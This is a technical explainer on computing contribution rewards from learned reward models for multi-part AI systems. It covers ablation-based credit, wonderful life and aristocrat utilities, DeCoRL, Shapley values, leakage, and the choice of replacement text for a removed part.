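# Contribution rewards from a learned reward model: scoring a part by removing it

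## Reward models, policy gradients and the problem of shared credit

A contribution reward is a training signal for AI systems that assemble an answer from several parts. A part may be a module in a pipeline, one agent in a team, a step of reasoning or a span of text. Computing the reward takes a reward model: a neural network that has learned, from human or automatic judgements, to give an output a numerical score. The reward model scores the complete solution, then scores it again with one part removed, and the part earns the difference:

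$$C_i = s(\text{full}) - s(\text{without } i)$$

*DeCoRL* (2025), a method for training reasoning modules that run in parallel, uses this definition. The subtraction comes from work in the late 1990s on teams of learning agents.

People use C_i both to train a system and to measure how much part i was worth. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and shifts towards whatever earned more reward, C_i determines how part i changes. An error in s(without i) often cancels out of the training signal but not out of the measurement, because of what a reward model's scores mean and how training uses them.

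### What a reward model's score means

The usual data for a reward model are comparisons. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons, connects such choices to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a labeller prefers response a to response b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

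Training adjusts the network until the choices that labellers made become as probable as possible. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, the loss on one comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,c) - r(x,d)\big)$$

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss line by line. The loss is large when the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one, and falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's. The reward model is typically a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the language model's final internal state into one number for the whole text.

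OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Every pair within a ranking became a comparison, so nine responses yielded 36. The reward model's scores rest on noisy labels, since the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted the other contractors' choices with about 70% accuracy.

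Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the score difference a plain meaning:

$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \log\frac{P(a \succ b)}{1 - P(a \succ b)}$$

The difference is the log-odds that a labeller prefers a. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. So if part i has a contribution reward of 1, we should expect a labeller who sees the complete solution beside the ablated one (the version without part i) to pick the complete one about 73% of the time. This rests on the large assumption that the reward model scores the damaged text as competently as the intact text.

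The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding a quantity b(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and concludes that the loss supervises which of two responses should score higher, but leaves open whether either is good. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore weak evidence about which answer is better. The InstructGPT team set the overall level by shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

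A contribution reward avoids this ambiguity because both of its scores are for the same prompt, so b(x) cancels, but terms that depend on the response remain. If a reward model has learned to score longer responses higher, the complete solution gains more from this than the shorter ablated one, and part i is rewarded for the length it adds.

An outcome reward model learns from solutions labeled correct or incorrect rather than from comparisons. It outputs a probability of correctness, so C_i is a change in that probability. A verifier is an unlearned check, such as running tests or matching a known answer. Its scores are 0 or 1, so C_i can only be −1, 0 or 1.

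### From scores to updates

Call the language model in training the policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Policy-gradient methods sample responses, score them, and change the model's parameters along

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here J is the expected reward and R is the reward of the sampled response. The gradient of log π is the direction that makes y more probable, and the factor in front sets how far to move and whether to move with or against that direction.

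The term b(x) is a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the sampled output. It changes how noisy the update is but not its average direction. Suppose every response to some prompt scores between 9 and 11. Without a baseline, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad, so a single update mostly reflects which responses were sampled. Subtracting 10 from each score makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in a team, the baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action.

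Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from the samples themselves. It draws a group of m responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_m)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_m)}$$

The advantage A_j replaces R − b in the gradient. Rewards of 3, 3, 1 and 1 become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and so do rewards of 103, 103, 101 and 101. Centring thus removes the prompt-only offset that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. The mean includes the response's own reward, so it is not quite a baseline in the strict sense, but this only shrinks the centred reward by a factor of 1 − 1/m. Standardising, however, can magnify errors in the reward model. If four responses score 2.01, 2.01, 1.99 and 1.99, their advantages are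 again +1 and −1, even when the gap of 0.02 is only error.

### One score, many parts

Now let the response consist of n parts, each with its own policy π_i. The update becomes a sum,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \,\nabla \log \pi_i(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

where x_i is whatever was visible when part i was written. The credit problem is the choice of the A_i. The simplest choice is the shared reward, which gives every part the score of the complete solution. GRPO in its ordinary form does the same within a single response, where every token receives one and the same advantage.

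When a sound plan is followed by a botched calculation, the score is low, and training on that shared reward makes both the plan and the calculation less likely. If the score is a sum of n independent contributions with equal variance, part i accounts for only 1/n of the variance in its own reward. With ten parts, nine-tenths of that variance is noise from the other parts.

The shared reward is correct in expectation, but its variance grows linearly with the size of the team, according to Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) in *COSAC*, a method for teams of agents that act in a fixed order. Averaging out this noise takes more samples, which may be acceptable for short outputs. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls uniform credit crude but concedes that it works for shorter runs. Runs have grown longer, though. Zhang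 cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With uniform credit, one wrong tool call at turn 3 of such a long run brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it.

### Wonderful life and aristocrat rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), working at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the idea of rewarding an agent by subtraction. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* stud​ies large groups of reinforcement learning agents in which a single function R rates the behaviour of the whole group. They wanted each agent to have a private reward that was both "factored" and "learnable". A reward is factored if, when the other agents' behaviour is fixed, any change that raises the agent's own reward also raises R. It is learnable if it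 responds strongly to the agent's own action and weakly to the actions of others.

The shared reward is factored by construction but, in a big team, hardly learnable. Wolpert and Tumer later compared it to stock options, which give an employee of a huge company the right incentive but almost no information about what to do. Rewarding each agent for its own work in isolation is learnable but not, in general, factored. For example, suppose two agents each choose a number and R is the product. Any reward that depends only on the first number ranks that agent's choices in one fixed order, but the order under R reverses when the second number changes sign. In general, no reward is both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable.

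Their compromise was the "wonderful life utility". Write z for the joint action of all agents and clamp agent i's component to a fixed default c:

$$W_i(z) = R(z) - R(z \text{ with } z_i = c)$$

In 1999 the default was zero, so W_i resembles the team reward minus what it would have been if the agent had never existed. The name refers to Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so it is a baseline in policy-gradient terms, and W_i ranks the agent's options exactly as R does. The other agents' behaviour affects both terms, and much of its effect cancels. In the additive case above, all of it cancels, and agent i receives its own contribution up to a constant. Nothing cancels in the product case with a default of zero, because the subtracted term is zero and the agent still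 receives the shared reward.

To clamp an agent, Wolpert and Tumer change its entry in the record of what happened and evaluate R again. They deliberately don't work out how the other agents would have behaved in its absence, and they counted this as a strength because it requires no model of the system's dynamics. But W_i therefore compares only the original record with the altered one. The effect of actually losing the agent may differ, since the rest of the team might have compensated.

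Two years later Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked which subtraction leaves the least noise. Under mild approximations the answer is an average over what the agent might have done:

$$U_i(z) = R(z) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_i}\big[R(z \text{ with } z_i = a)\big]$$

They named it the "aristocrat utility", since it compares the agent's actual action with its average one. But the average depends on the agent's current action probabilities, which shift as soon as the agent starts learning from the new reward. As a substitute that was easier to compute, they clamped the agent to its average action, even where that is not a legal move, such as one third of each of three options.

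Experiments favoured subtraction. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer had 60 agents choose which nights of the week to visit a bar that is unpleasant when too empty or too full. In all six versions of the problem, clamping to the average action did well and the shared reward did poorly. The choice of default mattered, since clamping to "attends every night" failed in the versions where agents went out on only a few nights. In Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, each agent decided whether to include one faulty device in a collection whose errors should average out. The aristocrat reward performed best, and with 1,000 agents it beat a greedy search by up to a factor of twenty. Adding agents improved the clamped version's results no more than it improved those of random choice.

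In all these tests, R was a known formula, so it was as exact for a clamped record as for a real one. A learned reward model may be less accurate on clamped records than on real ones, and most of the difficulties with contribution rewards come from this.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) applied the aristocrat subtraction to deep reinforcement learning in a method called COMA. The method uses a central critic, a network that estimates the team's return for any joint action, to average over one agent's alternative actions while the others' actions stay fixed. On a StarCraft unit-control benchmark, COMA learned faster and reached better final performance than other multi-agent methods of its type.

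Researchers applied both versions to language-model training within about a year of each other. In 2025, DeCoRL removed modules and rescored the remainder with a reward model. In 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues extended the aristocrat utility to agents that read one another's output before acting. By the end of July 2026, Zhang had counted 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training, four of them designed for multiple agents.

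## Computing a contribution reward, and what it does when parts overlap

### Removing one module at a time

*DeCoRL* describes a system that splits a reasoning problem among k small specialised models, its modules. The paper lists nine, including one that parses the problem, one that calculates, one that checks facts and one that verifies the logic. Every module receives the same input C (the problem with its constraints) and writes its output without seeing what the other modules write:

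$$O_i = M_i(C;\theta_i)$$

Here θ_i stands for module i's own parameters. Each output is a structured record with fields for its type, content, confidence and dependencies. A fixed composition function Φ puts the records into a common format and joins them into the complete solution. To find what module i contributed, the system runs Φ a second time with nothing in module i's place, and the reward model scores both versions:

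$$C_i = s\big(\Phi(O_1,\dots,O_i,\dots,O_k)\big) - s\big(\Phi(O_1,\dots,\varnothing,\dots,O_k)\big)$$

The other modules never read O_i, so the ablated solution is exactly what the system would have produced with module i switched off, and no module has to generate its output again. Wolpert and Tumer's altered records don't guarantee this match, and neither does removing one agent's output from a chain of agents that read one another's work.

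Part of DeCoRL's design is hard to reconcile with this isolation. Its modules include an integrator that combines the other modules' outputs and a verifier that checks consistency across steps, and neither could work from C alone. In the paper's worked example, two machines must make 180 widgets between them. One step ends with 60 widgets still to make, and the next assigns "the remaining 60" to the other machine. A module without access to the earlier step would have to redo that step's work to write this. If the integrator does read the other outputs, its text still reflects O_i after O_i is removed, so C_i is too small.

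Each module also earns a local reward, L_i, for which the same reward model scores the module's output on its own beside the problem. The module's final reward is a weighted sum:

$$R_i = \alpha L_i + (1-\alpha)\,C_i$$

Suppose a module has a local score of 0.6, and the solution scores 0.9 with it and 0.7 without it. The module's contribution is 0.2, and weighting the two terms equally gives a final reward of 0.4. *DeCoRL* introduces the weight α as learnable but later fixes it at 0.5. Fixing it seems wise, because an α trained to raise the final reward R_i would shift weight to whichever term is larger.

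Computing all k contributions takes k + 1 scorings, one of the complete solution and one of each ablated solution. Local rewards add another k. With nine modules, that is 10 scorings for the contributions and 9 for the local rewards. DeCoRL's training loop needs somewhat more, because it updates one module at a time on a fresh batch while the others stay frozen. It must therefore recompute s(full) for every module, which makes two scorings per contribution. It does this for both a preferred and a rejected output, since its loss compares the two. After each round of separate updates, a second phase unfreezes all the modules and trains them together on only the shared reward, s(full).

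### What the sigmoid does to the difference

DeCoRL's reward model passes its raw score z through a sigmoid, so that s = σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. This changes what a contribution means. Suppose removing a part lowers the raw score by 1. If the raw score falls from 4 to 3, the contribution is

$$\sigma(4)-\sigma(3) = 0.982 - 0.953 = 0.029$$

If it falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the contribution is

$$\sigma(0.5)-\sigma(-0.5) = 0.622 - 0.378 = 0.245$$

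The second part earns more than eight times as much for the same raw gap. The two cases differ only by a shift of 3.5 in the scores, an offset that depends only on the prompt and that Bradley-Terry training does not determine. This offset cancels when we subtract raw scores but not when we subtract their sigmoids, because it determines whether the two scores fall on the steep middle of the curve or on its flat end.

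As training improves the complete solutions, their scores move towards the flat top and every contribution shrinks, even if each part matters as much as before. Equal weights in R_i then no longer give the local score and the contribution equal influence, because the local score can still vary by 0.2 between outputs while the contributions stay close to 0.03.

The sigmoid preserves the order of the parts within a single solution. All contributions there share the same s(full), so the part whose removal lowers the raw score most also has the largest contribution after the sigmoid. However, the sigmoid distorts comparisons across solutions. Subtracting the raw scores instead avoids this, but the resulting reward has no fixed range.

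### When contributions add up to more than the total

*DeCoRL* gives two bounds for its contribution rewards:

$$-1 \le C_i \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i \le s(\text{full})$$

The sigmoid keeps every score between 0 and 1, so C_i, the difference between two scores, must lie between −1 and 1. For a given solution, C_i must lie between s(full) − 1 and s(full). If the full solution scores 0.9, each part's reward is between −0.1 and 0.9.

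The bound on the sum is supposed to stop the modules from jointly claiming more than the system achieved. It's false in general. Suppose one module writes down the equations and another solves them, and the reward model gives the complete solution 0.9. Without the equations the solution makes no sense and scores 0.1. Without the solving step there is no answer, and the score is again 0.1. Then

$$C_1 + C_2 = (0.9-0.1)+(0.9-0.1) = 1.6$$

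Both numbers are correct, since removing either module lowers the score by 0.8. But it is the same 0.8, so the sum counts it twice. With nine modules that all need one another, the sum would be 7.2.

The bound does hold if parts have diminishing returns, meaning that a part never adds more to a larger set of parts than to a smaller one. Write v(S) for the score of a solution that contains only the parts in the set S. The condition, which mathematicians call submodularity, is

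$$v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\;\ge\; v(B\cup\{i\})-v(B)\qquad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B \text{ and } i\notin B$$

We can see why this is enough by building the solution one part at a time. The gains add up to s(full) minus the score of the empty solution. Each part is added to a subset of the other parts, so by diminishing returns its gain is at least its contribution reward. The contribution rewards therefore add up to at most s(full) minus the score of the empty solution, which is less than s(full) because a sigmoid score is always positive.

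Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, study systems in which this holds. One of their examples scores a set of overlapping boxes by the total area they cover, so a new box adds less if others already cover part of its area. The bound on the sum helps guarantee that any stable outcome, in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone, reaches at least half the best possible value. The guarantee also assumes that returns diminish, that each agent's payoff is at least as large as its marginal contribution, and that every agent can see the others' choices. Coverage is a poor model of reasoning, though, because the last step of a derivation tends to add more when the earlier steps are in place.

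Because of the sigmoid, the sum of the contributions can exceed the bound even when the parts don't interact on the raw scale. Suppose two parts each raise the raw score by 2, whatever else is present. If the empty solution has a raw score of −4, the complete solution has a raw score of 0 and s(full) = 0.5, while either part alone gives σ(−2) = 0.119. Each contribution is 0.381, and their sum of 0.762 exceeds 0.5. If the empty solution has a raw score of 0, each contribution is 0.101, so they sum to 0.202, although together the parts raise the score by 0.482. Below the middle of its curve, the sigmoid makes independent parts look as if they need each other, and above the middle it makes them look redundant.

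A broken bound does very little harm when training separate modules. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) points out that agents' training signals need not sum to the reward. Each module is trained on its own signal, and no update uses the sum. But the contributions can mislead someone who reads them as shares. Suppose a solution is worth 0.9, with one part adding 0.3 regardless of the rest and two other parts adding 0.6 but only together. The contributions are 0.3 for the independent part and 0.6 for each part of the pair. Rescaled to percentages, they give the independent part 20% of the credit, although it supplied a third of the value.

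### When redundant parts earn nothing

Suppose two modules each contain the full answer. The complete solution scores 0.9, and it still scores 0.9 if either one is removed. Both contributions are therefore zero, even though removing both modules would reduce the score to almost zero.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect mutual masking. The parts are complete answers that a model samples for the same problem, and a group's value measures how many different correct lines of reasoning it covers. A group of m identical correct answers has value log(1 + ηm), where η is a positive constant (the formula also has a term for the size of each answer's embedding, set to 1 here). With η = 1 and four copies, the value is log 5 = 1.61, and removing one copy lowers it by only log(5/4) = 0.22. The four contributions add up to 0.89, a little over half of the group's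 value.

Partial overlap is more common than exact copies and harder to notice. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) had three agents answer medical questions and a judge model score every combination of their answers against a rubric. In one case the complete answer earned 14 points. Agents A, B and C had contributions of 0, 8 and 0, so 6 of the 14 points were not credited to any agent. The numbers fit a simple explanation, that A's answer was worth 6 points on its own and B's answer happened to cover all of them. Jiang and colleagues give a more complicated one, presenting this as a case without redundancy, in which credit depends on cooperation.

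DeCoRL's widget example has this kind of overlap too. Its last step checks the schedule by multiplying each machine's hours by its hourly output, which repeats the hours worked out in the two steps before it. Removing one of those steps leaves most of its content in the check. The local reward may make such overlap worse. A reward model that has learned to score answers will probably score a parsing module higher if it also solves the problem than if it only parses it. If several modules learn to do this, their local scores rise while their contributions fall towards zero.

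A reward of zero is defensible as a training signal. While the other module's output contains the answer, similar output from this module doesn't change the score, and the shared reward would give it only noise, with no useful direction. But treating zero as a measurement of what a module contributes can lead to serious mistakes. An engineer who prunes every module with a contribution near zero would delete both copies of the answer.

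Contributions can also be negative, most clearly when parts compete. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, two agents each propose an answer and a router picks the first agent's with probability 0.8. If both answers are right, the first agent's contribution is zero, because the system would also be right without it. If only the first agent is right, its contribution is 0.8. If only the second is right, the first agent's contribution is −0.8, because removing it would raise the probability of a right answer from 0.2 to 1.

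### Why one number per part is not enough

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no formula can give sensible numbers to both the pair of equation modules and the pair of duplicate modules, if "sensible" means that the numbers account for what every group of parts can do.

Once the scores are shifted so that v(∅) = 0, we can give each part a number d_i such that the numbers in every set S add up to v(S) only if the parts don't interact. For a set with one member, this requires d_i = v({i}), so the value of any larger set must be the sum of the values its members have alone. Ben-Gal and Tong's smallest example where this fails is a pair of agents worth 0 separately and 1 together. Their numbers would each have to be 0 and also add up to 1.

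The way out is to let a part's contribution depend on which parts are already present. Write d(i | S) for what part i contributes when the parts in S are in place, and require that the contributions add up to the group's value in whatever order we add the members. Only one definition satisfies this:

$$d(i\mid S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$$

To prove this, we add the members of S in any order and then add i. The contributions of the members of S must sum to v(S), and with i included they must sum to v(S ∪ {i}), so i's contribution is the difference. In the example, the first agent contributes 0 by itself and 1 if the second agent is present.

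A contribution reward is therefore one entry from a table with n·2^(n−1) entries for n parts, or 2,304 for nine modules. It is the entry in which S contains all the other parts, so it measures how much worse this solution would be without the part. That is a reasonable quantity to use when we are deciding how to change one part and leave the rest alone, but it doesn't measure what the part would add to a smaller or different set of parts.

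### The Shapley value, built from reward-model scores

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is the best-known way to boil the whole table down to one number per part. Imagine adding the parts in a random order and noting how much the score rises when part i joins. The average over all orders is i's Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

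N is the set of all n parts, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. In any single order, the increases add up to the value of all the parts minus the value of none, so the shares, which average these increases over all orders, do too. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) states this property.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a single piece of text. It splits a response into units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences, and defines v(S) as the reward model's score for the prompt followed by only the units in S, with blanks in place of the others. It sets v(∅) to zero, so the units' Shapley values add up to the score of the complete response.

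For two parts A and B there are only two orders, and the calculation fits on one line:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big]$$

Suppose A alone scores 0.5, B alone scores 0.2 and the two together score 0.9. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.6. B adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. The shares sum to 0.9, while the contribution rewards of 0.7 and 0.4 sum to 1.1. The table shows this case beside the two earlier pairs, with v(∅) = 0 throughout.

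| Pair | A alone | B alone | Both | C_A | C_B | φ_A | φ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal parts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Parts that need each other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Redundant parts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Shapley values add up to the correct total in both cases. However, they give parts that need each other the same scores as redundant parts, even though losing one part ruins the solution in the first case and does no damage in the second. A score of 0.45 each may be suitable for dividing a bonus fairly, but the contribution reward is better for deciding which module to protect from failure.

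A contribution reward can be a poor approximation of the Shapley value. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method named after Shapley for teams of agents that use tools. Because the full Shapley calculation is intractable, the method gives each worker agent a contribution reward: the score of the complete run minus the score with that agent masked out. This reward equals the Shapley value if the agents don't interact, but in the table it would be 0.8 or 0 where the Shapley value is 0.45.

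The sum matters in SCAR because one model writes the entire response and collects the rewards of all its units, whereas each of DeCoRL's modules pursues its own reward. If SCAR used contribution rewards, a response that scores 0.9 would receive a total of 1.6 when its two halves need each other and nothing when they repeat each other. The model would then learn to maximise something other than the score. Shapley values always add up to the response's score, and Cao and colleagues use this to prove that the best policy stays the same.

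That proof concerns total reward, but ordinary training algorithms credit each choice only with rewards that arrive after it, on the assumption that it can't affect earlier ones. SCAR gives each unit its reward at the point where the unit ends, but the size of that reward depends on the whole response, including what comes later. Suppose an opening sentence is worth 0.9 by itself. If the second sentence is worth nothing, even by itself, the opening gets 0.9 and the second sentence gets 0. If the second sentence repeats the opening, each gets 0.45. The total is the same, but repeating the opening raises the later reward from 0 to 0.45. An algorithm that ignores the earlier reward would therefore reinforce the repetition, whereas a contribution reward would give the repeated sentence nothing.

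Setting v(∅) = 0 also affects measurement. A prompt-only offset of b raises each unit's Shapley value by b/n, because each unit comes first in 1/n of the orders. If the offset is 4 and the response has eight phrases, every phrase receives an extra 0.5 regardless of its content. This doesn't change the differences between phrases within a response, but the sign of a phrase's Shapley value may be due only to the offset.

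### What the Shapley value costs

A direct calculation would go through all n! orders, or 362,880 for nine parts. Many orders pass through the same sets, so each set needs scoring only once. This still takes 2^n − 1 scorings if the empty set needs none. That is 511 scorings for nine parts and more than a million for twenty, while contribution rewards take 10 and 21.

Scoring every combination of agents to get Shapley values is practical for small teams. Jiang and colleagues did this for their medical questions, which took 7 scorings for three agents and 15 for four, compared with 4 and 5 for contribution rewards. With four agents, the contribution rewards only roughly matched the Shapley values' ranking of the agents, with a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The differences from the Shapley values, summed over the four agents, averaged 14.4 rubric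 points. When Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to divide the credit after one look, the correlation was 0.50 and the difference 7.5 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the contribution reward because it treats the Shapley value as the truth and rescales only the language model's guesses to the correct total.

Larger problems require approximations. Chen and colleagues enumerate all subsets for groups of up to eight answers and average over randomly drawn orders for larger groups. Scoring each subset takes little compute because its value is a formula applied to stored numerical summaries of the answers. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, have to run a reward model for every subset. They arrange a response's units in a hierarchy and use Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. This method tries combinations within a unit's own group but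 treats every other group as a block, either all in or all out. The number of scorings then grows with the square of the number of units instead of doubling with each new one. Even so, on a summarisation task with responses of about 53 tokens, crediting single tokens took 48 GPU hours per 1,000 training steps, compared with 7 for crediting phrases.

Using fewer scorings doesn't remove the other difficulty, which is that a Shapley value requires the reward model to score texts with many parts missing. A contribution reward uses only the complete solution and versions with one part missing. For a Shapley value, part i is equally likely to be added at any position in the order, so on average half of the other parts are absent when it is added. With nine parts, the comparison that includes the complete solution gets only one-ninth of the weight. The other eight-ninths goes to comparisons between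 two incomplete texts, some of which contain a single part with gaps in place of the rest.

One limitation of SCAR, according to Cao and colleagues, is that it assumes the reward model can score partial text meaningfully. They add that the method may not suit rule-based checks that depend only on the final answer, as in mathematics. Such a check would pass a text containing only the correct last line, so that line would receive a Shapley value of 1 and every reasoning step before it would receive 0.

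## Choosing what replaces the removed part

To compute the contribution reward for part i, we have to choose what replaces it in the solution. Deleting the part and closing the gap is also a choice of replacement. The replacement is part of the reward's definition, because a different one can change the same part's contribution and even reverse its sign.

Suppose a planner writes a plan, and a solver reads it and writes a solution. A reward model gives the plan and solution together a score of 0.80. The table shows three ways to remove the plan, with invented numbers.

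| Stand-in for the plan | What we score | s(without plan) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The solver's existing text, without the plan | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Deletion and re-run | New solutions that the solver writes without a plan | 0.50 on average | 0.30 |
| Fresh samples | Four new plans, each with a new solution: 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85 on average | −0.05 |

All three contributions are correct. The plan's text adds little to a solution that already follows it, having a plan helps the solver a lot, and this plan was slightly worse than the planner's usual plans.

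### Deleting the text or leaving a gap

The options that need the least compute generate no new text and require only one extra scoring per part. We can delete the part and close the gap, or leave a blank or an empty message in its place. Closing the gap can change the meaning of what remains. If we delete "not" from "the bridge is not safe", the reward model scores a fluent sentence that makes the opposite claim. A blank avoids this by keeping the gap visible, but the result looks less like ordinary text.

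Cao and colleagues regard SCAR's blanks as a practical approximation. Ideally, they say, the current policy would write new text for the missing units while the others stay fixed. That would require generating text for every subset. Language models also generate text from left to right, so ordinary sampling doesn't produce a middle that fits a fixed ending.

The formula in *DeCoRL* leaves the removed module's slot empty but doesn't determine what input the reward model then receives. A missing record and a record with empty fields would both fit the formula, and the reward model might score them differently.

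Reward models usually train on complete responses, so their scores may be unreliable when a part is missing. The problem is worst when the missing part contains the final answer. The reward model will still score a solution with no answer, but we can learn little from that score about how good the answer was.

### Leakage

Deletion gave the plan a contribution of only 0.05 because the solver had already used the plan's ideas in its solution. This is an example of leakage, in which deleting the text of part i leaves its influence on later parts that were written with access to it.

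Leakage can also reverse the ranking of two outputs. Suppose the planner writes a better plan, the complete solution scores 0.90, and the solver's text alone scores 0.88. The better plan's contribution is 0.02, less than the 0.05 that the worse plan earned. Training on these numbers would teach the planner to write plans that help the solver less. The subtracted score depends on the planner's output, so it is no longer a baseline.

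The same thing happens within a single response. The model generates each phrase from all the earlier ones, so if we blank out "let x be the number of widgets", the later lines still use x. DeCoRL's modules run in parallel, which avoids most of this problem.

The remedy is to re-run everything that came after the removed part. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) works this out for a related problem, erasing an item from the memory of a running agent. The agent's state after step t depends on its previous state and its latest observation:

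$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t;\theta)$$

A twin agent that never saw the item would have had the same states until the item arrived. We can therefore keep the run up to that point and redo only the rest, which also removes the item's influence on later summaries and plans. In a chain of n parts where each part reads all the earlier ones, removing part i means regenerating the n − i parts after it. Doing this for every part takes n(n−1)/2 generations, or 45 for a chain of ten. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, also re-executes the steps after a change. It logs which steps depend on which, and such a log could limit the re-run to the steps that the change affects.

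Re-running can value a part very differently from judging it by its text. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies agents that search for documents over several steps. It deletes one of the ten documents shown at some step, keeps the earlier steps as logged, and lets the agent continue. A document's static usefulness did not predict the effect of deleting it. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) removes one message from a pool and re-runs the integrator, the agent that combines the messages into an answer. Some messages with wrong answers raised the integrator's success rate. Such a message may, for example, contain a useful equation followed by an arithmetic error.

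Removing a message also shortens what the integrator reads, so a message could appear to help merely by adding length. In experiments with the language model Gemma, the benefit of the selected messages remained after checks for this effect. A simple check is to replace the removed message with filler of similar length.

### Running the system without the part

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, build a training signal from deletion and re-running. Their method, CCPO, trains a Thinker that writes intermediate reasoning and a Solver that reads it and gives the final answer. For each prompt, CCPO samples N joint runs and N more in which the Solver answers from the prompt alone. A verifier checks the answers, and the Thinker's contribution in run j is

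$$\Delta_1^{(j)} = R_{\text{joint}}^{(j)} - R_{\text{solo}}^{(j)}$$

The Solver writes its solo answer without seeing what the Thinker wrote, so there is no leakage. Li and colleagues require this in general: the run without an agent must not depend on what that agent did in the current joint run. The solo answer is also a complete answer, which a reward model could score about as reliably as any other. However, a Solver that has only trained with the Thinker's notes in its prompt may do badly without them for lack of practice, which would inflate the Thinker's contribution.

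This construction doesn't work for the Solver, because removing it leaves no final answer. CCPO instead rewards the Solver with a mixture of the standardised joint and solo rewards:

$$r_2^{(j)} = g\,z_{\text{joint}}^{(j)} + (1-g)\,z_{\text{solo}}^{(j)}$$

The weight g lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the Thinker has been helpful in the past. The mixture isn't a contribution reward, since neither term measures what would happen without the Solver. The two rewards also belong to different responses, so if training applies the mixture to the joint response, the solo term adds only noise.

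Removing an agent and re-running the system shows what the system would lose without it. Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three trained Thinker-Solver pairs. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for the smallest model, and by 1.4 and 1.6 points for the two larger ones, so the larger Solvers evidently did almost as well alone. These are single runs, and if the test set was MATH500, which has 500 problems, a drop of 1.4 points is seven problems.

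Deshmukh and colleagues object that having the Solver answer from the bare prompt is a shortcut specific to this two-agent arrangement. In a longer chain of planner, solver and critic, removing the solver leaves the critic with nothing to criticise. We could still run the critic, but its task would be different.

### Comparing a part with a default or with its usual output

Instead of removing a part, we can replace its output with a fixed default, as Wolpert and Tumer do with clamped actions. For a planner, the default might be "work through the problem step by step", and the contribution would measure how much better the actual plan is than this stock advice. Tumer and Wolpert allow any of the agent's possible moves as the default. The choice changes the size of the contribution but not the ranking of the plans, and a useless default makes every plan look valuable. Using a default requires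 one extra scoring, plus a re-run of any later parts that take it as input. Without the re-run, the reward model might score stock advice about algebra followed by a geometric solution.

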